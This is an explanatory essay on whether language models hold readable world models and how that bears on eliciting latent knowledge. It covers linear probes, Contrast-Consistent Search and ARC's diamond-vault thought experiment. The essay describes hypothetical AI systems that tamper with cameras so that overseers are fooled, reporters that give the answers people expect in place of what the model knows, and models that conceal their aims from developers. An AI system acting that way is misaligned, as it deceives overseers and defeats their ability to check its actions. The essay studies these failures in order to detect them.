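# How evidence about learned world models changed which alignment plans seemed viable

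## What a learned world model is and which alignment plans depend on one

A world model is information inside a neural network about the state of whatever its data describe, organised so that the network can use it to make predictions. For example, a network that reads lists of moves from a board game would have a world model if its internal numbers encoded the positions of the pieces. The model is "learned" if it formed during training because it helped with prediction, rather than being built in.

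AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. World models matter to alignment because a capable system may have information that its overseers lack and that its answers don't reveal. From 2022 on, experimenters found that networks trained only to predict sequences contain decodable information about board positions, places, dates and the truth of statements. Some alignment researchers concluded that people could read a model's knowledge directly from its internals. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "decodable" means.

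### Prediction, layers and activations

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training it does this over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights (its internal settings) to raise the probability of the token that came next. Developers don't separately give the model a map, a calendar or a list of true statements.

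Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each token starts out as a list of numbers. Every layer reads these lists, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the step in essence as

*h*(new layer) = *h*(previous layer) + attention output + MLP output

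where attention carries information from one token to another and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's list on its own. The list *h* is the activation. In the board-game networks that Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained, it has 512 numbers at each of eight layers. Anyone with access to the network can record every one of these numbers; the difficulty lies in saying what they stand for.

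### The dispute before 2022

Researchers disagreed for years over whether next-word prediction could teach a model more than surface statistics (regularities in which words appear near which others). In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known sceptical case. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, and they took that intent to be something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they argued that no amount of it can teach a model meaning.

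They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages over an undersea cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics but has never seen either island taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, and then cuts in to impersonate that speaker. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can only send back the sort of praise that followed similar messages. When she begs for a way to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it never connected "rope" or "stick" with any object.

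Even if all of that is true, the octopus might still keep track of who has how many coconuts. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested something similar in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They further trained two language models, BART and T5, on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and on transcripts of a text adventure game. Then they trained a simple classifier to work out each object's current state from the activations at the words that mention it. On the adventure game, the classifier for T5 got every fact about a situation right 53.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for guessing that nothing had changed since the start and 11.3% for a classifier on a network with random weights. On the beakers it did so only 14.3% of the time, though both baselines stayed below 1%. So the models held some record of the situation, but it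 contained many errors.

That did not settle the matter. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed language-processing researchers in May and June 2022. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether a model trained only on text "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The 327 respondents were about 5% of the eligible researchers and came disproportionately from the United States, so the survey is good evidence that researchers disagreed but a poor estimate of how many held each view.

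Later work on network internals mostly avoided the word "understand". According to Chawla and colleagues, the field has converged on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. (In reinforcement learning, the term has a stronger meaning: a model that computes what will happen after each action.) An outside observer may be able to reconstruct the hidden state from a representation even if the network doesn't use that representation.

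### Reading an activation with a linear probe

The simple classifier in such experiments is a probe. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations on many inputs, label each input for some property, and train the probe to predict the label from the activation. For a yes/no property, a linear probe computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a single number, and *w*·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes *w* and *b* but not the network.

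Suppose activations had only two numbers, the property were "the beaker is empty", and training produced *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −1. For an activation of (2, 1), the weighted sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) gives "empty" a probability of about 0.73. For (0.5, 2), the sum is 0.75 − 2 − 1 = −2.25, and the probability drops to about 0.10. On graph paper, *w* is an arrow, and moving an activation in the arrow's direction makes "empty" more probable. If a direction like this works across many inputs, the network has a linear representation of the property. Barez and colleagues think it is a useful approximation to say that networks store concepts this way, with good support for some concepts and clear counterexamples for others.

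Restricting a probe to a weighted sum makes its success more informative. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so a powerful enough decoder could in principle extract from an early layer anything that can be decoded from a later one. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recounts that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A strong decoder could identify objects from signals in the eye, although the retina itself does not recognise objects. A linear probe can do little computing of its own, so its success suggests that the network has already put the information into an accessible form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the linear classifier probe as a tool for studying layers, found that classes became easier to separate linearly with depth, as the networks rearranged information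 that had been there from the start.

Even a linear probe has hundreds or thousands of numbers to weigh, so it may succeed by fitting noise or by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. One safeguard is a control task, in which experimenters assign random labels to the inputs, train a second probe on those labels, and measure how much better the real probe does. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, noted that researchers had taken high probe accuracy as evidence of several different things, some better supported than others.

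### Decoding, use and belief

A probe supports the claim that someone can decode a property such as "the beaker is empty" from a network's activations. Discussions of world models often conflate this claim with two others, that the network uses the property and that the network believes it.

A network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the network score the two options as 0 and *Z* − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, which is always lower than the first, so the network picks the first option every time and is wrong on half the trials. Someone who looks at the second score can still determine the correct answer without error.

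To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene by changing its activations and watching the output. In the toy example, adding *w* to the activation (0.5, 2) gives (2, 1) and raises the probe's reading from 0.10 to 0.73. The probe's formula guarantees that increase, so researchers check whether the network then writes as if the beaker were empty, which would be evidence that it uses the direction. They can also erase the direction *w* by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. In the example, every activation would then get the same reading, σ(−1) or about 0.27. A drop in the network's performance would suggest that it had relied on the erased information, but the absence of a drop wouldn't rule this out, because the network may keep a second copy elsewhere. A third method, patching, copies activations from one run of the network into another.

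Li and colleagues used patching on the beakers. They wrote two texts with the same starting situation, one in which someone empties the first beaker and one in which someone empties the second. They then took the second text's activations for the description of the second beaker and copied them into the activations for the first text. The combined activations matched no text the model had read, but corresponded to a situation with both beakers empty. T5 then produced instructions that fitted two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two texts' unaltered activations. This is evidence that T5 uses the information about the beakers in its activations. Experimenters later got comparable results with networks trained on board games.

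Probing and patching can also give conflicting results. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a twelve-layer image network to count shapes, then compared a picture of two objects with the same picture after one was removed. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the patch of image containing an object. Yet copying the remaining object's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the patch looked the same in both pictures. In the final layers, probes on object patches were over 90% accurate, but copying the activation changed nothing. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images. This result from one small vision model doesn't show how often the same thing happens in language models, but it does show that probes can miss information a network relies on and detect information it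 doesn't use.

A pattern of activations doesn't count as a belief just because the network uses it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) summarises three criteria from Harding for when activations represent a property: they carry information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and they can misrepresent the property. The third criterion matters here because beliefs can be false. If a network mistakes a full beaker for an empty one, a probe that reads its belief should output "empty", while a probe that tracks the beaker's real state would output "full".

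A state that meets all three criteria may still represent someone else's opinion. To predict the next line of a conspiracy theorist's blog, a language model needs information about what the blogger thinks. That information could be decodable, drive the output and be mistaken about its subject, and still be the model's estimate of the blogger's opinion. For it to count as the model's own belief, one would want it to guide the model's predictions and actions regardless of who is speaking. Patching experiments on a single kind of text do not test for that.

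### The guarded vault

The gap between what a model believes and what it expects people to say is central to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including where people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

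"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The building is full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. The AI's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge which predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions that score well. It may find actions that swap the diamond for a fake, or that tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room, and the predicted footage would still look perfect.

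Extra cameras help only until the system finds a plan that fools those too. But to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and the hope is that it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

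Two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. A direct translator bases its answers on what the predictor has inferred. If the predictor kept a record of what is at every point in space, for example, the translator would search the record for the diamond and convert its coordinates into "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator ignores that record and answers with what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude.

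| What happens | Can people tell? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | No | No | Yes |

Training data can come only from the first two rows, where the answers agree, so both reporters get the same score. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. Nobody knew which reporter gradient descent would find. ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so it counted that uncertainty as a failure.

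A linear probe fitted to human labels is a very small reporter, so it has the same problem. A direction for "the diamond is there" and a direction for "a viewer would think the diamond is there" agree on every example that people can label correctly. A language model plausibly represents both, because predicting what people write depends partly on what they would think.

### Three plans and what they need from a model's internals

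Solving ELK requires that the model's activations contain the answer even when people couldn't work it out, in a form that some reporter can translate into human terms. That answer must also be distinguishable from the model's prediction of what a person would say, or the reporter may turn out to be a human simulator.

Honesty training aims to make a model say what it believes. It needs the model to have beliefs that are distinct from its statements and stable across contexts, because otherwise the statements have nothing definite to match. The training must also make the statements match the beliefs without changing the beliefs to fit or just teaching the model to say what its trainers accept.

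Internals-based oversight, in which people check a model's activations as well as its outputs, requires less because a warning sign only has to be decodable. Barez and colleagues note that a detector can work without showing that the network uses what it detects. But the sign must persist in situations unlike those used to fit the detector, because a probe may have picked up a correlation that holds only in its training data, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns.

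## The view that a model's knowledge can be read from simple internal structure

A probe trained on human labels learns only from questions that people can answer, so it may end up as a human simulator. In December 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues) proposed searching models' activations, without labels, for a direction with the logical properties of truth. On yes-no questions, the answers read from these directions were somewhat more accurate, on average, than the answers the models gave when asked. Collin Burns thought a refined version of the method might recover the beliefs of a model that knows more than any person.

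### Why do without human labels?

The usual ways of training a language model can reward false statements. A model that imitates human writing picks up common misconceptions. When a model is trained on people's ratings, a convincing falsehood scores as well as the truth wherever the raters can't check the answer, as in the vault example. Burns and his co-authors argued that the problem comes from the training objective rather than the model's abilities, so making models larger probably won't fix it.

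Burns thought this captured much of what makes alignment hard. If a model stayed honest however capable it became, people could ask it whether it was about to do something dangerous. To illustrate the difficulty, he imagined a future model, "GPT-n", that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it became good at predicting articles that nobody had written yet, it would know things that people don't, and nobody knew even in principle how to get that knowledge out. This problem is close to ELK, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that would hold in the worst case, while Burns was willing to rely on regularities that happen to appear in trained networks.

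Burns avoided labels because he wanted experiments on current models to be informative about later ones. Human feedback works on a model like GPT-3 because people can judge its answers, and it stops working where they can't. A method that uses no human judgments runs the same way whether or not people can judge the answers. Experimenters can therefore test it on questions whose answers they know, use those answers only for grading, and treat success as some evidence about questions that nobody can grade. He also ruled out using the model's own answers, since a language model's output is largely a prediction of what a person would write.

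Burns acknowledged a gap in this argument, which is that the model may change even if the method doesn't. He guessed that the models of 2022 had only a feature for roughly what a person would call true, whereas a superhuman model might also have one for what the model itself takes to be true. An experiment on a model with only the first feature can't show which one the method would find in a model with both.

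### Why truth might be a direction

Networks learn to track properties of their input, called features, when doing so helps with the training task. Image networks learn to detect edges. Language models learn to track whether a text is positive or negative in tone, because the next sentence will probably have the same tone. Burns expected tracking a text's accuracy to be useful in the same way. A passage that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so a model that tracks this can predict the continuation better.

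Burns also expected the feature to take a simple form. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, proposed as a speculative claim that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. Burns pointed to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". He also mentioned image networks trained without category labels, in which a linear probe can still sort pictures into categories with high accuracy.

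Even if a model represents truth as a direction, researchers still have to find it among all the others. Logic can help, because if a statement is true, its negation is false. Most of what a model represents doesn't reverse in this way. For example, a sentence about football is still about football after someone inserts "not". Burns and his co-authors reasoned that few features other than truth would reverse whenever a statement was negated, so a search for that behaviour might find truth without anyone labelling statements as true or false.

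### Contrast-Consistent Search, step by step

In Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the experimenter takes questions with two possible answers and writes each one out twice, once with each answer. For example, if the question is whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, one text ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". Exactly one text in this contrast pair is right, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which. The experimenter then runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each.

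The two activations also differ for the trivial reason that the texts end in different words, such as "Yes" and "No". A probe could detect the final word, give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, and satisfy the logic without identifying the correct answer. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, then do the same for the "No" activations.

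Suppose one number in the activation is 5 after a final "Yes" and −5 after a final "No", and the model adds 1 if the text is true and subtracts 1 if it is false. "Yes" texts then have values of 6 or 4, and "No" texts have values of −4 or −6. If the right answer is "Yes" for half the questions, the two groups average 5 and −5, and subtracting each group's average from its values leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one. If the right answer were always "Yes", the averages would be 6 and −6, and the subtraction would leave 0 for every text.

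Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so they didn't run into this. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, later trained CCS on unbalanced sets of solutions to school mathematics problems. It did significantly worse when every solution was correct, as expected from the arithmetic, but to their surprise it did no worse when every solution was wrong. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this step also assumes that, once the wording difference is gone, the most prominent remaining difference is between true and false.

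Next comes a linear probe on the normalised activations. Let *p*⁺ be its output for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ its output for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

loss = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second term is small only if the probe is confident that at least one of the two texts is false. For a probe that outputs *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

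A probe could bring the first term to zero by always answering 0.5, or the second by always answering 0, but no constant answer brings both to zero. A probe that always outputs *c* has a loss of (2*c* − 1)² + *c*², which is lowest at *c* = 0.4, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The best probe that ignores its input therefore has four times the loss of the one in the example. Because training can get stuck in a poor solution, Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times from random starting points and kept the version with the lowest loss.

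*p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", so CCS averages them:

answer = ½(*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻)

In the example this is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which counts as "Yes" because it is above 0.5.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gave every true text a 0 and every false text a 1 would also have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the better result. This uses a small amount of information from the labels, and it means CCS can't score below 50%. They suggested a way to identify the false side without labels if the model can handle "and". If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side where the probe puts the joined statement is then the false side. They described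 this as possible in principle and didn't use it in their evaluations.

### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues ran experiments on six language models and ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and physical common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from nearly every dataset and worded each dataset's questions in about nine ways. They compared CCS with asking the model directly, by checking to which of the two answers the model assigned the higher probability. Because models often favour one answer regardless of the question, the researchers shifted the threshold so that half the predictions were for each answer. They also trained a linear probe on the correct labels as an upper bound.

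| Model | Asking directly | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The headline gain of 4 points is the difference between the first two averages. Both averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the gain comes from T5, and the gain across the other four models averages less than 2 points. CCS reached 61.7% accuracy on GPT-J, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-J is the only one of the six models that purely predicts text from left to right, as most later chatbots do. Rewording the questions, though, changed CCS's accuracy only about half as much as it changed the accuracy of direct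 answers. The labelled probe's much higher scores suggest that CCS missed a good deal of what the activations contained, although labels also teach a probe what the task is.

Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS finds something other than the answer the model was about to give. In one test, they used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks. They gave it Amazon reviews with no blanks and put the candidate answer in the middle of the text, so the output at the end should carry little information. CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for their best method based on the outputs. They also trained CCS on Amazon reviews and applied the resulting direction to the other datasets. That direction averaged 71.8% accuracy over the whole collection, about the same as separate directions trained on each dataset. This is some evidence that the tasks share a direction related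 to correctness, and that CCS does not merely learn quirks of each task.

It's less clear how much the logic of truth contributes to CCS's accuracy. The paper also tests a cruder method, which takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and finds the single direction along which these differences vary most. This method has no consistency or confidence term, yet its accuracy was 70.1%, about a point below that of CCS. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs, which set a true and a false version of the same text side by side.

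In the test closest to the paper's purpose, the experimenters tried to mislead the models by inserting a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that the square root of a banana is 42 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates what it has just read should answer wrongly even if its activations still contain the right answer. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS, applied to the same model, went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

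This is only thin evidence that a model's knowledge survives when its output is wrong. Opening the prompt with incorrect answers had little effect on the other five models, and GPT-J's direct answers got slightly better. Correct answers affected UnifiedQA in a similar way, so the unusual opening may have disrupted its output without leading it to imitate falsehoods. CCS's accuracy also held up only when the activations came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. With activations from the decoder, which generates the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

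All these scores come from questions that people can answer, so they can't show whether the direction corresponds to the truth, what the model believes or what people commonly believe.

### What Burns did not claim

Before the experiments, Burns had been unsure whether anyone could sort statements into true and false from unlabelled activations even slightly better than chance, and the results made it clear that they could. He didn't think the paper showed that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone could separate a model's belief from its prediction of what a person would say. It hadn't recovered any superhuman knowledge or shown that future models would represent truth simply on questions that people can't answer, though he predicted that they would.

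The paper also didn't show that CCS would detect active deception. Burns had in mind models playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other, and models that conceal their aims from their developers. He said the field lacked good tests for both deception and superhuman knowledge, and that CCS might need changes before it worked. He called CCS a prototype. It sometimes did no better than chance, and it seemed less consistent on left-to-right models for reasons he didn't understand.

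The paper adds that a truth direction exists only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it. Burns and colleagues didn't know when this condition holds.

### Finding one belief among a few candidates

The condition is more worrying for a superhuman model, which might know a great deal without relating it to sentences. Burns compared this to MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman concepts have no connection to language. He answered with another thought experiment, in which someone prompts GPT-n with a series of questions that no person can answer, each followed by the right answer. A good enough predictor should continue with right answers, provided it knows them. Recognizing that the writer has been right so far would help it do this, and that means representing whether those answers are true. If a model didn't do this by default, Burns thought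 that a suitable prompt or a change in training could make it do so. He put the chance that this was broadly correct at 75–80%, and much of his confidence came from that fallback. Christiano also thought it more likely than not, but he questioned whether such a representation would be simple to decode.

The model might represent other things that pass the same logical test, such as what people would say. Burns had four hypotheses about how to pick out its own belief:

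1. GPT-n will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It may help the model to track whether a claim is true and whether people would accept it, but it has little reason to track whether Bill Gates would.
2. A method like CCS can find them all. After finding one direction, researchers would search for another with a low loss whose answers don't correlate with the first, and continue until they had the full set.
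3. One of these features is whether the input is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
4. Researchers can work out which one it is without labels.

If all this is right, very little information is missing at the end. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, wouldn't be very different.

In the easiest case there are two candidate features, what people would say and what the model believes. Burns suggested telling them apart by asking questions so hard that people have no opinion. The "what people would say" feature should then be near 50%, while the model's belief should be confident either way. One commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, and Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people clearly have no view.

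Burns also considered a harder case, in which the model represents what a misaligned AI would say. Researchers who had both this feature and the model's belief, but didn't know which was which, could still see where the two differed, and those would be the points at which the misaligned AI lies. Burns guessed that simulating a liar requires keeping track of its lies, so the activations behind the misaligned feature should predict the differences better than those behind the honest one. He offered this as a rough sketch, with no experiment to support it.

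The plan relies on there being few candidate readings, which logical consistency alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose a network stored 100 unrelated facts as 100 separate numbers, each +1 when a text asserts the fact and −1 when a text denies it. Reversing the sign of any of these numbers would still give opposite verdicts on every statement and its negation, so there would be 2¹⁰⁰ consistent readings, only one of which gets every fact right. Real networks are unlikely to be laid out this way, but a network might well store facts in groups, such as the claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Every group that can be reversed doubles the number of readings. Further logical checks would remove many of these readings. For example, a reading that accepts "Paris is in France" and "everything in France is in Europe" should also accept "Paris is in Europe". But a worldview that is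 coherent and false would still pass these checks.

Canavan and colleagues ran a test relevant to the hope of finding a model's belief by searching through many candidate directions. They collected 128 or 256 directions from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and combined their classifications. One version counted each direction for or against according to whether it agreed with the rest, and another weighted each direction by how well it did on an easy labelled task about which of two numbers is larger. The test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which can be sorted by political leaning as well as by accuracy. When the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method still sorted the statements mainly by political leaning, except for combinations of the directions along which contrast pairs vary most. That fits Burns's expectation that truth is often somewhere among the candidates, but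 none of the combinations worked reliably across the tests. Pooling hundreds of directions is also a different task from finding a handful and identifying one of them as the model's belief.

Burns later helped develop a method that keeps his premise but doesn't use activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, with Burns among the co-authors, describe the 2022 work as a study of "simple toy settings". Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of true/false labels that the model finds predictable from one another. The score for a set of labels is

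*U* = *α* · Σ log *P*(label *i* | example *i*, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each label and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Llama models trained on the resulting labels scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. On school mathematics the scores were 77.0% and 78.1%.

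Wen and colleagues also chose a task that the model does better than people, judging which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the method reached about 80%, as did training on the correct labels. This supports Burns's claim that a method without human labels can outperform human judgment. It doesn't support the claim that truth is a simple direction, because the method uses the model's predictions, which Burns had avoided doing in 2022. The method also finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

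## The view that finding a world model leaves the hardest problem unsolved

Christiano and colleagues posed ELK a year before the CCS paper, and they assumed a model that already understands the world well. An experiment that finds board positions or dates inside a network therefore confirms something ARC had assumed. It doesn't show how to translate the network's representation into answers, or how to tell a real translation from a good guess about what people would say.

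In the main test case of the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the vault's predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. One variable might stand for whether the diamond is in the room and another for the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables it can observe, computes probabilities for the others, and uses these to predict what the camera will show next. This was a generous assumption, because such a predictor is far tidier than anything experimenters find in a language model. ARC still couldn't find a training strategy guaranteed to produce an honest reporter for it, and doubted that the messier structure of real networks would make the job easier.

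### Ontology mismatch

A model's ontology is the set of concepts in which it represents the world. Suppose the predictor represents a room as atoms and the forces between them. The arrangement of the atoms determines how many people are in the room, but no variable represents "person". To answer a question about people, a reporter would need a rule for which arrangements of atoms are people, one that includes someone asleep under a blanket and excludes a mannequin. Nobody can write that rule down. People can only check a reporter's answers in rooms they can see, and in those rooms a human simulator gives the same answers as a reporter that follows the rule.

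Christiano and colleagues used physics as an illustration and didn't expect the gap between a model's concepts and ours to be so clean. They worried most about internals that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions at all. In 2021 they could understand some of the structure inside large language models, but much of it was still unclear to them. They thought the models might mostly use human concepts that researchers hadn't located yet, but also that models might become harder to understand as they passed human ability.

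Later probing results favour the more hopeful possibility, that networks' concepts match human ones, at least for the properties that experimenters tested. If a weighted sum of a network's activations recovers a date, the network's concept of dates hardly differs from ours. But experimenters pick properties that people already have words for, so the results are weak evidence about how much of a network's information fits human concepts.

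### The builder and the breaker

ARC works on the problem as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who tries to describe a situation in which it would fail. The breaker specifies how the predictor works inside and how people label the data, then describes a bad reporter that would do at least as well in training as the honest one. The builder can argue that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would still find the honest reporter. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new strategy.

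The scenario can be unlikely as long as the failure is blatant. The model must understand the question and have the information to answer it correctly, yet give an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, such as where the diamond is. The clearest case is a model that correctly predicts the consequences of a theft while its reporter answers that no theft happened.

Christiano and colleagues ruled out a strategy if it failed in even one unlikely scenario. They feared that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, too late for anyone to develop another. This approach also let them test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

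A further reason, given by a commenter on Burns's plan, is that people will want to train models against the reporter's answers. If a reporter approves one bad plan in 10,000, a search through a million bad plans will find about 100 that it approves. A reporter that relies on convenient features of today's networks might therefore be useful for spot checks but dangerous as a training target.

### Letting the saboteur write the labels

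Observers can't label well-hidden tampering, so one strategy in the ELK report has a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose a person looking for weaknesses in the camera's software could think of 100. The operator exploits number 9. The observers think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, see no sign of any of them, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observers contradicts the operator's label and is penalized in training, while a direct translator gives the correct answer.

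The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. Checking everything a person could think of would take too much computation, so this reporter does the best it can. It misses tampering only where the predictor misses it too, and in those cases the direct translator is also wrong, so the two score equally again. Later, the AI finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows, which corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The thorough observer has no concept of such an attack, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

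The builder could use AI assistants to teach people the missing science. ARC argued that this could fail even if the assistants were honest, because gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less compute than it takes to explain them. Christiano and colleagues compared training a more powerful AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, which could take far more compute. ARC wants a solution that needs only a little more compute than the original model, and within that limit the operator might never come to know as much as the predictor.

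### Why a complexity penalty can favour the human simulator

If two reporters give identical answers throughout training, something other than their answers has to decide between them. One candidate is simplicity. Training would then minimise

total = error on the training questions + *λ* × complexity of the reporter

where *λ* sets the price of complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. A direct translator only has to record how each human concept appears in the predictor. Say the simulator takes 1,000 units to describe and the translator takes 50. Neither makes errors in training, so the penalty selects the translator. The builder can widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator then needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of its model of human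 reasoning.

The breaker makes the predictor bigger. The human simulator still takes 1,000 units, because its size depends only on people's model of the world. The translator grows as the predictor's model becomes more different from theirs. Counting the people in a room may be easy if the predictor represents solid objects, but it takes more steps if the predictor represents molecules, and more again if it represents atoms or the fields of fundamental physics. Once the translator needs 2,000 units, the penalty favors the human simulator, and raising *λ* favors it more strongly. Christiano and colleagues conceded that the example isn't realistic and that physics doesn't have endless layers, but they thought it plausible that translation was already quite complex for existing networks.

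Using a linear probe is an extreme version of this penalty, since it excludes every reporter more complex than a weighted sum. This works well if the model represents "the diamond is there" as a direction in its activations. But if the honest answer takes a long calculation, no linear probe can give it, and the best-scoring direction may instead represent what people would say.

ARC thought penalising the reporter's computing time was more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened, and a direct translator can reuse that work, whereas a human simulator has to reason afresh from the footage. The breaker replied that reasoning as a person would might not take much computation on the cases used in training. ARC couldn't rule out a dataset hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage, and left the question open. At the time, Christiano put the chance that ELK has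 a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The exchange between Christiano and Burns

Christiano mostly agreed with Burns's plan, and his comments on it relied on the same comparison of complexity. He wrote that if truth is a direction, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, and extracting the model's beliefs should be relatively easy. Human labels would also work in that case, so he thought that whether a method used labels mattered less than how simply the model represents truth. He saw methods without labels as mainly a way to validate results.

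Burns replied that he had slightly misunderstood what others thought about such methods. He still hoped to list enough logical properties to single out the truth, and he doubted that human oversight would help much with that. He said he objected more to plans that rely heavily on human feedback, such as having AI systems debate each other, than to Christiano's current thinking on ELK.

Christiano had a much less clear picture of why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims in ordinary language simply. For him, the main question was whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode than "minimize loss", which means using the model's knowledge to give whichever answer scores best in training. He didn't find Burns's argument on this point very convincing. Language models learn from text written at a human level, which anchors their representations to what people say,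 and he worried about what would happen without that anchor. He wanted to see such methods tried on Go-playing networks, which haven't learned from sentences. Burns agreed and said he was working on that kind of thing.

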